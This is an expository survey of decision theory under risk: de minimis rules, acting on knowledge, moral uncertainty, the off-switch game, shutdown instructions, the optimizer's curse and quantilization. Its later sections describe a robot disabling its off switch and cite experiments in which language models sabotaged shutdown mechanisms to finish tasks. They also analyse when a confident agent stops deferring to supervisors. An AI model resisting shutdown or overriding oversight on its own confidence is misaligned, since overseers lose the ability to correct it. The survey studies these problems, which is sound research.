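Finding asbestos of either colour is therefore exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal colour. If a danger is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts must count too, so the agent can't justify ignoring the whole danger by dividing it into parts.

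Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, gives the rule in terms of states. The agent sets aside every state whose abnormality is above a threshold t and averages over the others:

NDEU(A) = Σ Pr(S | N) × U(A, S),

where N is the proposition that none of the states set aside is the actual one. Abnormality determines which states count, and probability determines how much weight each of them gets.

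Smith's rule also treats lotteries differently from accidents. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend. They would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that the drive was more likely to kill someone. A probability cut-off lets the agent ignore the death in the lottery if there are enough tickets, but Smith's rule never does, because some ticket has to be drawn and all the tickets are equally normal, so each has an abnormality of 0. A fatal accident on the drive, by contrast, would need an explanation, such as brake failure.

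On this view, whether the agent should go ahead in the standard example depends on where the 0.5% chance of disaster comes from. Suppose an engineer has taken a part at random from a batch of 200, one of which is faulty. A disaster would need no special explanation, so the agent must count the risk, and should not go ahead if the loss would be 10,000. Now suppose that several independent inspections have cleared the project, and a disaster could happen only if all of them had gone wrong. The agent may then ignore the risk and go ahead, even if the loss would be a million.

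Smith describes a problem for his own rule and leaves it open. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up the roof of a building, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so the failure of any one would be abnormal. By the axiom above, a collapse would be just as abnormal as a single failure, so the rule might allow someone thinking of moving in to ignore it. Yet if each support has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 9.5%.

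### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise three objections. The first is that an agent may choose an act that is never better than another and sometimes worse. For example, two playground paints might be identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the agent ignores the possibility that such a child will visit, it will rank the paints equally.

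Smith replies that a defender could accept this, or could break ties by ordinary expected utility, so that the agent would choose the safe paint. The tie-breaker works only when the options are otherwise exactly equal, so if the dangerous paint were a penny cheaper, the agent could buy it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's second objection is that an agent could ignore risks that are cheap to deal with. Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, for example, are abnormal conditions that can kill but are inexpensive to treat. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, her *not* having the disease may be what needs explaining. Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipated this and pointed to Lyme disease, which can be hard to recognise. Smith thinks that someone planning a trip abroad is entitled to ignore the chance that he has it if he has no symptoms and knows of no tick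 bite. This is plausible for a traveller, but less so for a health service deciding whether to offer everyone a cheap test for a disease, when the people the test would help most have no symptoms yet.

The third objection is that the rule may let agents ignore the most severe possibilities. Some building materials release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in small amounts. Higher levels are more dangerous but also more abnormal, so the rule may tell agents to consider moderate levels and let them ignore the deadliest. Smith replies that knowing that levels are low on average does not make a high level abnormal in his sense, whereas a thorough test that found no radon would. But he accepts that an agent may sometimes ignore an extremely severe possibility, and thinks this is correct. Suppose that the route to one of two grocery shops passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises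 the chance of hitting an envoy's car and so causing a nuclear war. A shopper who took this into account might have to choose the other shop, even if it was further away and more expensive.

Smith also allows agents to use ordinary expected utility. If a danger is abnormal and the possible loss is 10,000, the agent in the standard example may therefore go ahead or hold back. Under his theory, an agent may sometimes ignore a far-fetched danger but never has to be more cautious than expected utility requires.

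### Acting only on what one knows

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley propose that when the best option depends on whether a proposition is true, an agent may treat that proposition as a reason for acting if and only if the agent knows it.

Hawthorne and Stanley's main example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket. You reason that the ticket will lose, that you will get nothing if you keep it and a cent if you sell it, and that you should therefore sell. This is absurd, since the ticket's chance at the first prize alone is worth 50 cents on average. They argue that this reasoning fails because you don't know that the ticket will lose, even though the probability is 99.99%.

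The rule doesn't stop people acting under uncertainty, because they can know what the chances are. A driver who doesn't know where a restaurant is can turn left because three of the five people he asked pointed that way. A surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation because the odds are good, but wrong to perform it on the grounds that the patient will survive.

For Hawthorne and Stanley, whatever an agent knows has a probability of 1, even if the agent feels less than certain. Someone who knows that she turned off the coffee pot should not go back to check just because she is anxious. The 0.995 in the standard example could therefore lead to different decisions:

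- If it is a known failure rate, the agent does not know that the project is safe, and should still hold back if the loss is above 1,990.
- If the agent knows that the project is safe and is merely nervous, the probability is really 1. Going ahead is worth 10, whatever the loss.
- If it is a guess, the agent may not use it as a reason, though it may use any facts it knows that bear on the project's safety.

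In Pascal's mugging, too, if Smith knows that the stranger is bluffing, he can leave the threat out of his calculation. Baker accepts that this may work for outlandish factual claims, but denies that anyone knows every extreme moral theory to be false.

Critics object that someone might have every reason to think she knows something and still be mistaken. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that if she acts on it, she breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, argues that it can be permissible to treat something as a reason without knowing it. The disagreement matters more for assigning blame than for deciding what to do, since she can't tell that she lacks knowledge.

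A more serious objection is that an agent who assigns probability 1 to every known fact should bet on any of them at any odds. The agent would accept a contract that paid a cent if the fact was true and killed ten children if it was not. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that an agent may stop knowing the fact when the stakes rise. They admit that this does not cover small bets at extreme odds, such as risking three dollars to win a tiny fraction of a penny. They also suggest that someone who accepts a terrible bet on a known fact may be choosing correctly but showing a dangerous disposition, because she would accept the same bet in similar cases where she only seemed to know.

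### Whether high stakes change belief

If knowledge depends on the stakes, a test proposed by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath can help show how much evidence it requires at a given level. They proposed that if you know something, your preferences should be the same as they would be on the assumption that it is true. In the standard example, the agent should go ahead with the project on the assumption that it is safe. With a credence of 0.995 that the project is safe, the agent should also go ahead without that assumption, as long as the loss is below 1,990. Above that, the agent fails the test and doesn't know that the project is safe. The agent therefore stops knowing this at exactly the loss at which maximising expected utility already requires holding back, so the test adds nothing to the decision.

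Hawthorne and Stanley think this gets the explanation backwards, and that the agent's lack of knowledge is why it should not act. But then they need an independent account of how much evidence knowledge requires at each level of stakes. Otherwise, the agent has to work out whether to act before it can tell what it knows.

Some philosophers think that high stakes affect knowledge only by affecting belief. In *Credal Pragmatism*, Gao discusses a case in which Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. Sarah happily gives the one on the right to a friend with no allergies, but she gives tuna to her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy. On one account, Sarah is as confident as before, but needs more confidence to count as believing that the sandwich is almond butter. Gao argues that her confidence itself falls, since it would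 be odd for her to say, "I'm exactly as confident as before, but I no longer believe it."

Gao's claim describes how people normally think, and it would be risky as advice to an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the thought of losing 1,000 lowered the agent's credence in the standard example from 0.995 to 0.985. Going ahead would then have an expected utility of −5.15, and the agent would hold back because it had counted the loss twice, once in the utility and once in the credence.

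A threshold for belief also leads to the *lottery paradox*. Suppose an agent believes anything to which it gives a credence of at least 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. This resembles the problem of dividing a danger, since in both cases the agent dismisses, one at a time, small chances that together are too large to ignore.

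### Huang's simulations

A belief threshold might still be useful to an agent with little time. Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, tested this with simulated doctors who had to find out which of 5 to 15 diseases their patients had. The doctors knew how common each disease was and received one new piece of evidence at each of up to 100 time steps, while the patients' risk of death rose. Each doctor prescribed a treatment as soon as she believed a diagnosis. The right treatment lowered the risk and the wrong one raised it.

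Each case had between one and five patients with the same disease, and the doctor's score was the number expected to survive. Huang compared five types of doctor, running each type 3,000 times for each number of possible diseases.

| Diseases the doctor considers | Credence needed for belief |
|---|---|
| All | 0.9 |
| All | Typically from 0.85 with one patient to 0.95 with five |
| The four most likely | 0.9 |
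| The two most likely with one patient, rising to six with five | 0.9 |
| The two most likely with one patient, rising to six with five | 1 |

The doctors who required certainty did worst in every condition. They reached no diagnosis in 75% of their runs, and in 97% of the runs with five patients. None of the other four types did best in every condition. Their scores were similar when there were few possible diseases, but when there were many, the doctors who considered only the most likely diseases did considerably better because they decided sooner.

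Raising the threshold for larger groups of patients backfired when there were many possible diseases. The cautious doctors were more accurate when they made a diagnosis, but they often ran out of time. Huang concludes that no simple threshold works well everywhere, and that a threshold flexible enough to do so might be too complicated to save any effort.

The simulations are a poor test of whether higher stakes call for more confidence. Having five patients instead of one multiplies the benefit of the right treatment, the harm of the wrong one and the harm of delay by the same factor, so a doctor who maximised expected utility would make the same decisions for five patients as for one. Huang notes that a higher threshold might work better if errors were more harmful. All the simulated doctors also used thresholds, so the results don't show how they would compare with a doctor who decided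 when to stop directly from her credences.

The doctors who ignored unlikely diseases did well, which gives some support to the de minimis rule as a way of saving time. But missing a rare disease was no worse for them than any other wrong diagnosis, whereas in the standard example the agent loses 1,000 only in the unlikely state.

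## Uncertainty about one's own values and the case for deferring

An agent can identify every relevant danger and still be wrong about how bad each one is, for example by giving no weight to the animals that a project would harm. An agent that suspects its values are wrong can include that doubt in its calculation or leave the decision to someone who knows better.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The *choiceworthiness* of an act is how strong the reasons for choosing it are, according to some moral theory. An agent that is unsure which theory is right can weight each theory's verdict by its credence in that theory:

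EC(A) = Cr(T₁) × CW₁(A) + … + Cr(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A),

where CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of act A under theory Tᵢ. The best-known rival is to follow the most credible theory and ignore the rest.

Suppose the agent knows exactly what the project will do, but has a credence of 0.8 that only people matter and 0.2 that the animals matter too. The agent can also go ahead with safeguards that protect the animals but leave people slightly worse off.

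| | Only people matter (0.8) | Animals matter too (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Go ahead with safeguards | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows its most credible theory goes ahead without safeguards. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness adds the safeguards, even though each theory ranks some other option higher, much as Jill prescribes the drug she knows is not the best. If safeguards aren't available, the second agent holds back. It would go ahead only if its credence that the animals don't matter were above 100/110, or about 0.91. This threshold comes from the same break-even formula as before, with theories in place of states.

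Following the most credible theory also makes the decision depend on how the agent counts theories. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which only people matter, and 0.2 in each of three theories on which the animals matter in slightly different ways. The most credible theory favours going ahead, although the agent is 60% sure that the animals matter. If the agent counted the three as one theory, it would hold back.

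In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli uses the name "uncertaintism" for the view that people should treat doubt about basic moral questions more or less like doubt about facts. He discusses three worries about it: whether moral claims can have probabilities between 0 and 1, whether values are comparable across theories, and what to do about doubt at higher levels. The first worry arises because a basic moral truth presumably could not have been otherwise. But the same is true of mathematics, and someone who has only skimmed a long proof can reasonably be 90% sure of the theorem. Higher-level doubt is harder to deal with. An agent that can't decide between maximising expected choiceworthiness and following its most credible theory needs a rule for that doubt, but it may doubt that rule too, so at some point it has to take a rule as given.

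Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the comparison between moral and factual doubt because they think what a person morally ought to do doesn't depend on how confident she is in various moral theories. This may be right about blame, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which theory is true. Even someone who accepts the comparison need not simply average across moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an outcome twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility, so an agent could also be averse to risks of doing wrong.

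### Comparing values between theories

The table assumes that a unit of value is worth the same under both theories, but neither theory supplies an exchange rate between them. Multiplying all the figures for "animals matter too" by the same positive number wouldn't change what that theory recommends, but it could change what the agent does. If each of those units is worth only 0.05 of a unit under the other theory, going ahead without safeguards has an expected choiceworthiness of 8 − 1 = 7, and is better than holding back. Holding back is better only if the exchange rate is above 0.4.

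One theory with extreme stakes can also outweigh all the others. If the agent has a credence of just 0.001 in a theory on which harming the animals is worth −1,000,000, that theory alone lowers the expected choiceworthiness of going ahead by 1,000. This is another case of fanaticism. Further study of the project might rule out a far-fetched factual threat, but it can't remove this problem. The effect doesn't always favour caution either, because going ahead could have enormous value on a different improbable theory.

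In *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where theories are comparable, and a kind of voting where they are not. *Variance voting* rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, which prevents any theory from dominating through its scale alone. Suppose an agent applies it to two options, going ahead without safeguards and holding back, with 80% credence that only people matter and 20% that the animals matter too. Going ahead is then worth 2 more than holding back if only people matter, and 2 less if the animals matter too. Its expected advantage is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so the agent goes ahead. But with just two options, the method always favours the one backed by the larger share of the agent's credence, so a 20% chance of doing something monstrous would never stop the agent.

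Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that agents can do without theories. In her method, the agent divides its credence among more limited normative hypotheses and maximises expected value over those. One such hypothesis might be that the harm to the animals matters ten times as much as the benefit to people. Most people have opinions like this without a complete moral theory.

*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that her method doesn't avoid the problem of justifying value comparisons, because that problem isn't specific to theories. It also argues that agents can still use the method. The problem can return when, for example, an agent has a credence of 0.9 that an action's harm matters a tenth as much as its benefit, and 0.1 that it matters ten times as much. If the agent counts the benefit as 1 under both hypotheses, the expected harm is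 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so it should hold back. If it counts the harm as 1 under both, the expected benefit is 9 + 0.01 = 9.01, so it should go ahead. The agent's credences don't determine which of the two values to hold fixed.

An agent can use expected utility to handle doubt about its own values only if it has a common scale for comparing them. Without one, it can't calculate a break-even credence.

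### Agents that misjudge their own credences and utilities

An agent may also be unsure what its own credences and utilities are. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a credence is 0.5239 or 0.5240, and people are often surprised by what they turn out to want. Philosophers call a condition *luminous* if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that an agent's credences, utilities and available acts, which together they call its *decision situation*, are not luminous, and that decision theory should change as a result.

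In Isaacs and Levinstein's example, Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. By her own credences, the bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she should take it if she maximises expected utility. But because her credence is in fact 1/2, she is bound to lose $1. They think a choice that is bound to turn out badly in this way can't be rational.

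They propose that the agent calculate expected utility with its credences conditional on D, the decision situation it is actually in:

EU(A given D) = Σ Cr(S | D) × U(A, S).

The agent doesn't need to know what D is, just as ordinary expected utility depends on an agent's actual credences whether or not the agent can identify them. Under the new rule, Jane refuses the bet because, given that her credence in rain is 1/2, it is certain to be 1/2.

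The rule can change the decision in the standard example too. Suppose the agent's credence in safety is 0.995, but it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it has exactly this credence. Perhaps it tends to reach that figure when it has been hasty, so its credence in safety is 0.98 conditional on its credence being 0.995, and 0.99875 conditional on its credence being anything else. The weighted average is 0.995, so ordinary expected utility favours going ahead. But if the agent conditions on its credence being 0.995, going ahead has an expected utility of −10.2, so under the rule it should hold back.

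I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence supports the change, at least when the agent's acts don't affect which state it is in. The theorem compares choosing with one's present credences to choosing with credences conditional on the true answer to some question, and it doesn't require the agent to learn that answer. By its present credences, the agent should therefore expect to do at least as well under the new rule.

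Isaacs and Levinstein also show that an ordinary maximiser can lose money whatever its credences are. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each equally likely. She can buy two bets, which cost 25 cents each and have a prize of $1. The first pays if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the second pays if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she gives the first bet a 30% chance of winning and the second 20%, so she buys only the first, which can't win. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the second, which can't win either.

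The main objection is that nobody could knowingly follow such a rule. It would have an agent bet her life, for a nickel, that she is in the decision situation she is actually in, even though she expects to lose and die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary expected utility is no better as a guide for someone who can't identify her own credences. Their proposal makes most sense as advice to a designer, who can build a machine to respond to facts about itself that it doesn't know.

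The rule corrects for an agent's ignorance of its values, but not for errors in them. If the agent gives the animals no weight, conditioning on that fact leaves them with no weight.

### The off-switch game

Deferring can protect against wrong values if someone else has better ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal argument for deferring. In its model, a robot aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

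Let u be the act's utility for the human. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth E[u], the expected value of u. A rational human allows the act only if u is not negative, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never lower than u or 0, deferring is at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better than both if the robot thinks u could be positive or negative.

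In the standard example, going ahead is worth 4.95 and deferring is worth 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 0 = 9.95. The supervisor acts as a perfect test, and the difference of 5 is the value of that test. Expected-utility maximisation therefore leads the robot to defer without a separate safety threshold, provided that the robot has the right goal, the supervisor knows whether the act is good, and asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking reduced the payoff by 1, the robot would stop deferring once its credence that the act is safe rose above 0.999.

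The supervisor's decision must also depend on u. If the robot shut down at random, as it might in a lightning strike, the chance of shutdown would give it no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. For fallible adults, they use a model in which mistakes are common only when little is at stake. The human allows the act with probability

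1 / (1 + exp(−u/β)),

where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, a supervisor in the standard example would wrongly stop a safe project 27% of the time, but would practically never allow an unsafe one. Deferring would still be worth about 7.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a normal distribution for u when they analyse this model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this analysis represents an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, an unrealistic account of how people make mistakes.

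A designer might try to ensure deference by making the robot very uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

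### When deferring stops paying

A supervisor may make mistakes even when the stakes are high. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the project is safe. Deferring in the standard example is then worth

9.95 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9.95 − 14.95e.

This falls below 4.95, the value of going ahead at once, when e is above about 33%. The limit is much stricter for a more confident agent.

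| Credence in safety | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring, no errors | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 4.95 | 9.95 | 33% |
| 0.9995 | 9.495 | 9.995 | 4.8% |
| 0.99995 | 9.9495 | 9.9995 | 0.5% |

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes this point with an assistant called Rob, who could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking her first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But she might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. If the chance that her answer is misleading is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

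Neth points out that deferring differs from learning, since an agent that defers has to accept the supervisor's answer, while one that only learns it can still do as it likes. With a 2% error rate, Rob values deferring at slightly less than 40. He values listening at exactly 40, because he would book regardless of what Alice said. If the supervisor in the standard example is wrong 40% of the time and rejects the project, the agent's credence in safety falls only to about 0.9925. That is still above the break-even probability, so an agent that has kept the final decision goes ahead anyway.

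Refusing to defer is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. But the agents that most need supervision include those that are confidently wrong. An agent that puts the chance that its action is safe at 0.99995 will refuse to defer to a supervisor who errs 1% of the time, even if the real chance is 0.98. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying a robot's values correctly. Neth replies that they would instead have to give it the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard. He is most worried about irreversible acts, such as a cure for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

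Neth also argues that some agents might not value learning at all. Good's theorem can fail for agents that use Buchak's theory or a set of probabilities, since they may give more weight to the risk of being misled by evidence than to its potential benefits. The theorem also requires agents to be certain that they will update correctly, which realistic agents cannot be, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

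These failures don't always make an agent refuse supervision. If the supervisor never errs and her decision is final, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives in every state, so maximin and Buchak's theory favour it too. Dislike of risk can strengthen the case for deferring even when the supervisor is fallible. In the standard example, an agent with Buchak's r(p) = p² would defer at error rates of up to about 38%, compared with 33% for an expected-utility maximiser. Neth's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that deference is guaranteed. How often agents would refuse depends on their confidence and their supervisors' reliability.

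### Incomplete preferences and shutdown instructions

Benavoli and colleagues reformulate the off-switch game so that the robot learns the human's utility from a record of her choices. They prove, within expected-utility theory, that a robot with no uncertainty about that utility never defers to a human who sometimes errs. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 imperfect choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

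Their next result requires giving up the completeness axiom. Suppose a manager cares about both cost and fairness. One plan scores 8 for cost and 2 for fairness, and another scores 3 and 7. If she has to pick one, she may choose the first on a day when she gives cost more than half the weight and the second on a day when she gives it less. A robot that assumes she has one fixed utility function would treat the reversal as a mistake, so it has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues criticise the usual way of training language models on human preferences because it forces people to make choices like this.

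They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and giving the robot several utility functions. These functions then never all rank acting above deferring to a rational human. This is weaker than the result in the original game, where deferring was at least as good as any other option. When the utility functions conflict, the robot may have no preference between acting and deferring. As with Bewley's unanimity rule, it needs a further rule to choose, and deferring by default could be one.

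Benavoli and colleagues also consider a robot that receives an instruction to shut down. It should comply, but should not try to cause or prevent the instruction, and should otherwise do its work well. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

A designer could give the robot a bonus for following the current instruction, whether that is to stop or to continue. If the bonus is 50, the robot will stop instead of completing one project worth 10. But if it could complete six such projects by ignoring the instruction, it would carry on, because 60 is more than 50. If the number of tasks is unlimited, no finite bonus is large enough, and an infinite one would leave the robot unable to compare the tasks themselves.

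Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obeying the instruction lexical priority over the task, using pairs of utilities like Smith's. After an instruction to stop, stopping is worth (1, 0) and completing six projects is worth (0, 60), so the robot stops. If it may continue, it compares tasks by the second number. Such utilities are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no amount of the lesser good can outweigh the greater one. They violate the continuity axiom, so this solution goes beyond standard expected utility. It is needed only if the possible gains from disobedience have no upper limit, because otherwise a large enough finite bonus for obedience works.

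The proposal also relies on the human giving the right shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues allow her to make mistakes about tasks, but assume that an instruction to stop is simple enough for her to get right. With strict priority, a car that took such instructions from a toddler would have to stop whenever the child pressed the button. They address this by making stopping safe, as when a qualified pilot can take over from an aircraft's autopilot.

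## Why the option that looks best may be less safe than it looks

The agent in the standard example assesses a single project. An agent that assesses many projects and chooses the one that looks best will tend to choose one it has overrated.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, where the true value is the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. The analyst's estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options the highest averages about 1.54, and with 30 about 2. An analyst who takes the highest estimate at face value will overestimate that option's value by these amounts on average.

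The effect doesn't depend on errors being normally distributed or options being equally good. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and that estimate is right on average. So the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best option's true value, and so at least as high as the true value of whichever option the analyst picks.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three evenly spaced options. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

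The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that overestimating an option's value doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. When all three options are worth 0, the analyst couldn't have chosen better. But a safety decision usually includes the option of holding back, whose value the agent knows. If holding back is worth 0 and ten projects are each worth slightly less, the agent will usually find a project that looks well worth doing, and go ahead when it should have held back.

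The choice can also go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that a charity evaluator may rank an intervention first because its effects are more uncertain. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels, the highest of the nine was 60, so someone who trusted the labels would have picked that box and got 45 coins instead of 50.

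Setting a pass mark has a similar effect, even if the agent doesn't rank the options that pass. Online companies test changes to their products on random groups of users and launch those that do well. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that the experiments chosen for launch often overstate the benefits. According to Mudd (2025), the bias grows with the noise in the measurements and with the pass mark, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the pass mark is 2. Among the changes that pass, those with a true effect of 1 will have an average measured effect of about 2.5, and those with a true effect of 3 will average about 3.3.

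The effect can be expensive. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, studied 5,610 highway projects in California, where the state usually hires the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final costs $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute only about 24% of the overrun to a general tendency to bid too low, and the rest to the state's choosing low bids. Nobody can observe what the projects would have cost with the losing bidders, so this split depends on the assumption that true costs vary among contractors in much the same way as bids do.

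### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the option's value and combine it with a prior, which describes what such options are usually worth. Suppose true values have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the errors have a standard deviation of τ. An estimate v then becomes

corrected estimate = [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × v + [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] × m.

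The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected figure is to the prior mean m. If σ and τ are both 1 and m is 0, the correction halves every estimate. The highest of ten estimates then averages about 2.18 before the correction and about 1.09 after it. The corrected average equals the average true value of the option the agent picks.

An unbiased estimate is right on average among options with the same true value, but an agent that has to choose needs a figure that is right on average among options with the same estimate. The correction provides that figure. Once the agent has it for every option, choosing the option with the highest figure creates no bias, and the agent doesn't need to apply a further penalty for having considered a thousand options instead of ten.

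Probabilities need the same property, known as *calibration*. A calibrated agent's credences match the frequencies, so 99.5% of the projects it gives a 0.995 chance of being safe are safe. Simeone (2026) shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent with calibrated predictions can maximise expected utility and trust the utility it calculates. He also points out that calibrated predictions can be uninformative. If 90% of all projects are safe, an agent that gives every project a 0.9 chance is calibrated but can't tell which ones are safe.

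The correction can reverse the decision in the standard example. Suppose 4.95 is an estimate of what going ahead is worth, with an error of 5, and similar projects are worth −5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The corrected estimate is −0.025, so the agent should hold back. If similar projects were worth −4 on average, the corrected estimate would be 0.475, and the agent should go ahead. If they were worth 0 on average, the correction could never make a positive estimate negative.

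A wrong error model leaves part of the bias in place. In the example with ten options, an agent that thinks its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the true figure is 1, will still overrate its choice by about 0.65.

The shape of the error distribution can matter more than the average size of the errors. Suppose the errors usually have a standard deviation of 1, but one estimate in 100 is a blunder with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 3 is probably sound, and its corrected value is about 1.5. An estimate of 10 is almost certainly a blunder, and its corrected value is only about 0.1. An agent that doesn't allow for blunders would correct the 10 to 5 and choose the option estimated at 10.

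Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected estimates are still estimates, so the agent faces the same problem. The objection holds if the prior is wrong, and a good prior is hard to learn because the agent sees outcomes only for the options it chose. In one of Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulations, general optimism caused 44% of the disappointment. A standard regression on the chosen options put that share at 100%, while a method that also used the estimates for the rejected options put it at 49%.

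### What selection does to a safety check

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, 100 of them unsafe. A safety check passes every safe plan and 1% of the unsafe ones. On average, 901 plans pass and one of these is unsafe, so a plan chosen at random from those that pass has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. With the payoffs in the standard example, its expected value is about 8.9.

Now suppose the agent takes the highest-scoring plan that passes, and the unsafe plans score highest, perhaps because they save money by leaving out precautions. The agent will pick an unsafe plan whenever at least one passes. The chance that the check catches all 100 unsafe plans is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent picks an unsafe plan about 63% of the time. The expected value of carrying out its choice is about −630, although the check and the plans are the same as before.

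A wider search increases the danger for the agent that takes the highest score, but not for the one that draws at random.

| Number of plans (10% unsafe) | Chance that a random passing plan is unsafe | Chance that the highest-scoring passing plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |

With 1,000 plans, the highest-scoring one would reach the break-even probability of 0.990 only if the check passed no more than about one unsafe plan in 10,000. Engineers who tested the check on randomly drawn plans would find that it misses 1% of the unsafe ones, but they couldn't tell from this how often it would fail when an agent searches for the highest score.

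The 63% figure assumes that a plan's score is related to its danger and that the check makes its mistakes independently. If scores had nothing to do with danger, taking the highest would be as safe as drawing at random. To see why independence matters, suppose the check fails completely 1% of the time, passing every plan, and otherwise catches every unsafe one. A random passing plan is still unsafe about 0.1% of the time, but the agent that takes the highest score picks an unsafe plan only 1% of the time.

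### Quantilization

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. Her *q-quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-ranked action in the distribution.

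MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the idea with a system for curing cancer. The system might score well by causing another fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People would rarely do this, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour is unlikely to do it.

The guarantee follows from a limit on each action. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, can make an action at most ten times as likely. Let c(a) be a hidden cost of the action, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

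Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

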